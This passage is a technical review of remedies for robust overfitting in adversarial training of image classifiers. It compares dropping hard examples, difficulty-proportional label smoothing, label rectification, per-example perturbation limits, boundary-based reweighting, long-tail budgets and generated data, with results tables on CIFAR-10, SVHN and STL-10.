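The first three measures summarise a picture's whole history, so they should give similar rankings. Dong and colleagues found that learning stability ranked pictures consistently across random starting weights, training methods and network designs. It also correlated with the network's confidence in the correct class on the clean picture, how early the network first classified the picture correctly under attack, and adversarial distance. Pictures with low stability were more likely to lie near the decision boundary, so many of the pictures that cause problems in adversarial training are also easy to attack.

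One team can class a picture as a hard example while another classes it as a small-loss example, because a loss at one moment can be very different from a long-run average. Suppose a network trains for 160 epochs and misclassifies a picture under attack for the first 100, then memorises it and gets it right for the last 60. The picture's learning stability is 60/160, or 0.375, so it may well count as low-quality. By epoch 150, though, its loss could be close to zero, and Yu's ranking would place it among the well-fitted pictures.

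This can reconcile the findings only in part. Pictures that were easy from the start also have small losses late in training, so a method that acts on every small loss affects them too. If they contribute to robust overfitting, Lee and colleagues' account is incomplete. One could test this by dividing the pictures with small losses late in training into those that were always easy and those that the network had only recently memorised, then removing each group in turn. If the memorisation account is right, only removing the recently memorised pictures should prevent the fall in robust test accuracy.

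The rankings also don't separate the different reasons why a picture is hard. Liu and colleagues found that the hardest pictures in CIFAR-10 and SVHN were much more varied than the easiest, with some ambiguous and some wrongly labelled. Removing all of them together raises robust accuracy in many settings, but this doesn't show that a clear photograph of something rare is harmful. The long-tail argument suggests that such a photograph could even help if the network is large enough to learn it robustly.

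## Dropping, softening or reweighting atypical inputs in training

If hard pictures lower robust accuracy, the obvious remedy is to train on them less. Most of the proposed methods change one part of the adversarial-training objective, which we can write as

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, tᵢ) ].

Here wᵢ is the weight of training picture i, εᵢ is its perturbation limit, and tᵢ is its label, written as a list of class probabilities. Standard adversarial training sets every wᵢ to 1, uses the same ε for every picture, and gives the annotated class a probability of 1.

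| Remedy | Change for a hard picture |
|---|---|
| Dropping | wᵢ = 0 |
| Softening | tᵢ gives the annotated class a probability below 1 |
| Adaptive budget | εᵢ is smaller than ε |
| Reweighting | wᵢ is below 1, or above 1 under the opposite policy |

### Where to draw the line

Dropping pictures requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on the size of the attack. Lee and colleagues extended their toy model so that pictures vary continuously in difficulty. Each picture has a robust feature with an average value of αη in the direction of the correct class, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for harder pictures. An attack of size ε can cancel or reverse this feature, on average, if αη ≤ ε. If η = 2 and α is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the pictures are hard in this sense at ε = 1, but only an eighth at ε = 0.25. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where dropping the hardest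 tenth helped at 8/255 and hurt at 2/255.

The best cut-off also depends on the dataset and the training method. Under standard adversarial training, dropping the hardest tenth raised robust accuracy from 35.20% to 40.87% on SVHN, but only from 33.12% to 33.15% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. With TRADES, the gain was larger on STL-10 (1.75 points) than on SVHN (0.33 points), so the difference isn't explained by dataset size alone. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training pictures and SVHN has 73,257.

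A single cut-off also affects some classes more than others. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, but the hardest pictures are mostly of birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. When Lee and colleagues dropped the hardest pictures regardless of class, robust accuracy with TRADES rose from 54.08% to 54.64%, but it rose only to 54.22% when they dropped the same number from every class. Most of this small gain seems to depend on removing more pictures from the hard classes, which could be a problem for anyone who needs the classifier to recognise those animals.

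### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues' own remedy avoids a cut-off. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS) keeps every picture but makes its label less certain the harder it is. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Run adversarial training with ordinary labels for 90 epochs, and count how often the network misclassifies the clean version of each picture.
2. Rescale these counts so that the easiest picture has a score sᵢ of 0 and the hardest has a score of 1.
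3. Give the annotated class a probability of λᵢ = 1 − (1 − λ) · sᵢ, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Train for another 20 epochs with the new labels.

λ is the probability of the annotated class in the hardest picture's label. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used λ = 0.5, so the label of a picture with a difficulty score of 0.5 has a probability of 0.75 for its annotated class and about 0.028 for each of the other nine. They changed the labels ten epochs before the learning rate dropped, because that is when networks start to memorise hard pictures. They scored clean pictures because adversarial examples change with the training method and from epoch to epoch.

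Unlike AR-AdaLS, DPLS gives each picture its own score and aims to improve robust accuracy instead of calibration.

Lee and colleagues also tried to prove that λᵢ should be proportional to α, the strength of the picture's robust feature. Their proof chooses the λᵢ that minimise the weight on the memorisation feature minus the weight on the robust feature. Up to a constant factor, this difference is

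Σᵢ (2λᵢ − 1) · η · (γᵢ − αᵢ),

where γᵢ is the strength of the picture's memorisation feature. Each term is a straight line in λᵢ, so the minimum is at one end of the allowed range. The best λᵢ is 1 if αᵢ exceeds γᵢ. If γᵢ is larger, the best value is 0.5, which makes the label uninformative in this two-class model and has the same effect as dropping the picture. The calculation therefore supports a sharp cut-off rather than proportional smoothing. In practice, though, nobody can measure α exactly, so gradual smoothing may still be safer than a cut-off in the wrong place.

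The experiments are stronger evidence for DPLS. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under Adaptive Auto Attack. Uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

| Dataset and training method | No remedy | Hardest 10% dropped | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
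| CIFAR-100, standard | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 29.01% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, standard | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46% | 47.79% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10, standard | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 34.91% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

DPLS was best in every row, although its lead over dropping was sometimes less than a point. Uniform smoothing lowered robust accuracy in four of the eight settings. The comparison between DPLS and uniform smoothing is fairest on CIFAR-10 with standard training, where they softened labels by almost the same amount overall (the average probability of the annotated class was 0.897 for DPLS and 0.900 for uniform smoothing). DPLS was still two points better, so the choice of which labels to soften matters there.

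DPLS also helped at smaller perturbation limits, where dropping pictures could hurt. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 71.96% to 74.01% at 4/255 and from 83.04% to 84.51% at 2/255.

On SVHN with standard training, DPLS raised accuracy under a weaker, repeated-step attack from 52.88% to 76.53%, more than three times the gain under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although the network remains vulnerable. They did not see this on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, DPLS also improved accuracy from 61.13% to 62.14% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels and so does not depend on gradients.

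Any loss of clean accuracy was small. Across the eight settings in the table, the largest was 0.79 points, on STL-10 with standard training, and clean accuracy rose by 2.54 points on CIFAR-100 with TRADES. Strengthening the smoothing by reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training from 87.13% to 85.20%, with no gain in robust accuracy.

The hard classes benefited too. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five hard CIFAR-10 classes, while it rose from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easy ones. With TRADES, the hard classes gained only 0.64 points. Because these figures are averages, accuracy could still have fallen on unusual pictures within a class.

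DPLS can use other difficulty scores, including the C-score of Jiang and colleagues. With C-scores from ordinary networks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.80% to 52.90%, about half the gain from counting mistakes during adversarial training. Because the C-score involves no attack, this gain suggests that softening the labels of atypical pictures helps. The larger gain from counting mistakes suggests that these mistakes better identify the pictures that cause trouble.

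### Labels from the network's own predictions

DPLS divides the leftover probability equally, so an ambiguous ship is as much a frog as an airplane. Other methods let a network's predictions decide which alternatives are plausible. Self-adaptive training replaces the fixed label with a running average of the predictions:

tᵢ ← m · tᵢ + (1 − m) · f(xᵢ),

where m sets how slowly the label changes. Suppose m = 0.9, the label starts with a probability of 1 for "ship", and the network keeps giving "ship" a probability of 0.6. After ten updates, the label's probability for "ship" is about 0.74. If the network learns to recognise the ship, its label becomes more certain again, whereas DPLS fixes the label after scoring the picture.

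Lee and colleagues compared several methods for reducing robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, all with standard adversarial training. Temporal ensembling uses averaged predictions as labels. Distillation trains a network on the predictions of other networks, and weight averaging combines a network's weights from different points in training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
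| No remedy | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 52.94% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 52.84% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 88.28% | 53.49% |
| DPLS | 86.17% | 53.98% |
| DPLS and weight averaging | 87.14% | 55.91% |

After 200 epochs of training, DPLS had about one point higher robust accuracy than self-adaptive training but lower clean accuracy. DPLS reduced clean accuracy by about one point, compared with almost no reduction in the shorter runs. Only distillation with weight averaging improved both measures compared with training without a remedy.

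Implicit label noise is one reason why a network's predictions might be better labels than the originals. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, prove that the share of labels that attacks make wrong is, with high probability, at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − s.

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels on clean pictures, so 1 − q measures ambiguity. L limits how fast the true class probability can change as the picture changes, σₘ and σ_M bound its curvature, and s is a sampling error that shrinks with more training pictures. For small ε, the leading term grows with both attack size and ambiguity. This fits the finding that dropping hard pictures helps more against larger attacks. However, the proof assumes that the true class probability curves upwards in every direction around each picture, which is a strong condition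 in thousands of dimensions.

Their experiments are more direct evidence. They attacked a random set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once and then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, even though no new attacks were generated during training. Training on the unaltered pictures caused no such overfitting, and neither did training on pictures with random noise as large as 80/255. Changing the pixels is therefore not enough to cause this overfitting, and the wrong-label account explains why perturbations aimed at the class cause it when random ones do not.

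They also continued adversarial training for far longer than usual. In a fairly large network, robust test error rose as expected, then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training shows the same pattern when many labels are wrong.

Their remedy is to replace each label with a rectified one:

tᵢ = r · f_T(xᵢ + δ) + (1 − r) · yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the original label and f_T gives the predictions of an already adversarially trained network after temperature scaling. If r = 0.5 and that network gives an attacked ship a probability of 0.6 for "ship" and 0.3 for "airplane", the new label gives them 0.8 and 0.15. Dong and colleagues choose r and the temperature automatically, by a method similar to confidence calibration, to reduce the estimated label noise as much as possible. They report less robust overfitting and better performance across several datasets and network designs. The main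 extra cost is training another network first.

### Smaller perturbations for hard inputs

Instance-wise adversarial training keeps each picture's label unchanged but gives each picture its own perturbation limit εᵢ. One simple rule raises the limit when the network withstands an attack and lowers it when the attack succeeds. Pictures farther from the decision boundary therefore get larger perturbations.

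In Lee and colleagues' linear example, an attack of size 1 raises the hard input's contribution to the gradient from about 0.27 to 0.50. An attack of size 0.25 raises it only to about 0.32, so the input influences training much less. A smaller perturbation is also less likely to make an ambiguous picture's label wrong. Unlike dropping the picture, weakening the attack keeps its clean information in training, which should help clean accuracy.

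Liu and colleagues found that methods that reduced robust overfitting all avoided fitting hard pictures under attack, by adapting either the inputs or the labels. Adapting the inputs has a drawback, because an attacker doesn't have to respect the limits used in training. A network trained on a hard picture at 2/255 hasn't been directly trained to resist a perturbation of 8/255 on similar pictures. If the picture is rare but clear, using the smaller perturbation could sacrifice robustness the network might have learned.

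### More weight near the boundary

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends the opposite. It gives more weight to pictures close to the decision boundary, which an attacker can most easily move across it, and less to those far away. The paper argues that a network has limited capacity and shouldn't use much of it on pictures that are already safe.

The method estimates a picture's distance to the boundary by κ, the smallest number of steps that a repeated-step attack needs to make the network misclassify it. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, the weight ω is a function of the picture, its label and κ. The objective is

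min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ω(xᵢ, yᵢ) · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) requires the weight ω to be non-negative, to never increase with κ, and to average 1 over the training pictures. For example, if half the pictures have an unscaled weight of 3 and the other half 1, rescaling gives them 1.5 and 0.5. All weights stay at 1 for an initial period, presumably because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned the task.

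This policy could also increase the influence of bad labels. A mislabelled picture that the network assigns to its real class counts as an error before any attack, so κ is 0 and the picture gets the maximum weight. Dong and colleagues found that unreliably learned pictures tend to lie near the boundary, which suggests that many of the heavily weighted pictures are the ones other teams recommend dropping or softening.

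The reported gains depend heavily on the attack used for testing. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports very good resistance to the repeated-step attack used in training, but also reports that the method does not perform equally well against all existing attacks. Liu and colleagues evaluated methods with AutoAttack and concluded more generally that those which emphasise fitting hard pictures do not achieve true robustness.

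MART, a related method, weights its loss using the network's confidence in the correct class, to emphasise misclassified pictures. Lee and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it had 59.05% robust accuracy under a repeated-step attack, slightly above the 58.46% for TRADES. Under the stronger Adaptive Auto Attack, MART had 52.19% and TRADES 54.08%, so testing with only the weaker attack would have favoured the method that was less robust under the stronger one.

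When Lee and colleagues used their difficulty scores to reduce the weight of hard pictures instead of softening their labels, robust accuracy with standard training rose from 51.80% to 53.20% under the stronger attack, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 86.10%. DPLS, which uses the same scores to soften labels, did better on both measures. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a picture with a low weight still pushes the network towards complete certainty, whereas a soft label does not.

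Reweighting can also fail badly. When Lee and colleagues tried a reweighting method from Liu and colleagues in standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell to 25.91%. Liu and colleagues had reported results for the method only in faster adversarial training and in fine-tuning with extra data, so this result is better evidence of the method's limits than of how well it works in its intended use.

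### Rare classes and unusual members of common classes

These remedies all act on individual pictures, but sometimes a whole class is rare. An ordinary picture of a bird belongs to a rare class if the dataset contains only a few dozen birds, whereas a bird seen from an odd angle is atypical of its class even if there are thousands. Class rarity is easier to measure than atypicality within a class, because it only requires counting labels.

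When one class is much more common than another, a classifier can reduce its overall error by moving the boundary towards the rare class. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang team that studied blind spots) counters this with RobustLT, a method that allows larger perturbations for rare classes in training. The larger perturbations raise the training loss on the rare class, which pushes the boundary back.

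For example, suppose two classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at +3 and −3, and the class at +3 is five times as common. If both classes have the same perturbation limit, the best boundary is closer to the rare class. With limits of 0.5 for the common class and about 1.26 for the rare one, the best boundary is at 0, halfway between the two centres.

For several classes, RobustLT sets the limit for class y to

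ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(log K_y) / Σₖ P(k) · √(log Kₖ),

where P(k) is the share of training pictures in class k, and Kₖ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class k. The setting α (unrelated to the earlier feature strength) controls how much the limits differ, while the average limit over the training pictures stays at ε. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 pictures in the largest class and 100 in the smallest, α = 0.3 and ε = 8/255 give the largest class a limit of 5.6/255 and the smallest about 12.9/255. RobustLT also increases every limit gradually from zero during training, to keep the attacks from changing too abruptly.

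The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after adding RobustLT. "Balanced loss" is an existing method that adjusts the class scores for class frequency. The ratio is between the sizes of the largest and smallest classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Training method and ratio | Clean, all classes | Clean, 8 rarest classes | Robust, all classes | Robust, 8 rarest classes |
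|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 | 74.3% → 78.1% | 68.9% → 73.5% | 35.1% → 37.2% | 24.5% → 28.1% |
| Standard, 100 | 51.0% → 53.1% | 40.5% → 42.1% | 25.2% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 13.7% |
| Balanced loss, 50 | 77.1% → 77.6% | 72.5% → 73.8% | 38.0% → 42.1% | 28.6% → 36.0% |
| Balanced loss, 100 | 75.1% → 73.5% | 70.6% → 68.9% | 34.9% → 39.3% | 26.4% → 32.3% |

RobustLT improved robust accuracy on the rare classes in every row, but in the last row it lowered their clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The averages for the balanced loss at a ratio of 50 imply that robust accuracy on the two most common classes fell from about 75% to 67%. Whether the gains justify these losses depends on the consequences of the errors.

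Under AutoAttack, which is more reliable, Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains at a ratio of 50, with overall robust accuracy rising by 0.1 to 2.9 points across six training methods. They acknowledge that the method requires class frequencies in advance and that its formula comes from a simple model with linear classifiers and Gaussian data.

RobustLT enlarges perturbations for classes with little data, while instance-wise training shrinks them for hard pictures. Both policies can be sensible. A shortage of bird pictures shifts the decision boundary against all birds, so larger perturbations can suit the whole class. Smaller ones can suit an ambiguous picture of a bird, because its label becomes doubtful under attack. But the policies conflict on an ambiguous picture from a rare class. RobustLT gives it a large perturbation, like the rest of its class, which may be the worst treatment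 for that picture.

### Adding data where coverage is thin

Developers can also add pictures, rather than change how a network uses the ones it has. Xiong and colleagues conclude from their survey that robust classifiers need more training data than merely accurate ones, and list real and generated pictures as sources. If the boundary is poorly determined where pictures are sparse, adding more there should help. But Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding data unrelated to the original dataset reduced robustness.

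Lee and colleagues tested their method with a million extra pictures from a diffusion model, using a form of adversarial training that can learn from unlabelled data. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of TRADES trained on the original 50,000 pictures. Their 2026 paper used a diffusion model from 2020, so newer generators might do better.

| Training data and labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
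|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Original pictures, DPLS | 85.36% | 55.19% |
| With generated pictures | 84.82% | 57.26% |
| With generated pictures, DPLS on originals only | 84.36% | 57.35% |
| With generated pictures, DPLS on generated only | 85.20% | 57.62% |
| With generated pictures, DPLS on both | 84.43% | 57.81% |

The million extra pictures came with a gain of about 3.2 points, nearly three times the gain from DPLS alone, although the training methods differ slightly. Using DPLS with the larger dataset added only 0.55 points. More data may reduce the harm done by hard pictures, or the generated set may contain fewer of them.

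None of these results shows that the gain came from filling sparse regions rather than from volume alone. If a kind of picture has a probability of 1 in 50,000, we should expect one in the original training set and 20 in a million generated pictures, provided that the generator reproduces rare kinds at their natural rate. The larger dataset then covers both rare and common kinds better. Generators may also produce too few rare pictures, in which case most of the extra data would fall in regions that were already well covered.

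Dong and colleagues' removal experiments are some evidence against a simple coverage account, because removing the least reliably learned pictures lowered robust accuracy much less than removing pictures at random. But a single odd picture may do little for robustness even if twenty similar ones would be enough to learn from. To separate the effect of coverage from that of having more data, one could add the same number of generated pictures either at random or near training pictures with few neighbours, and compare robust accuracy on typical and atypical test pictures. The neighbour score would have to be computed without an attack, and the generated pictures would need equally reliable labels in both cases, since wrong labels in sparse regions could cancel the benefit of adding pictures there.
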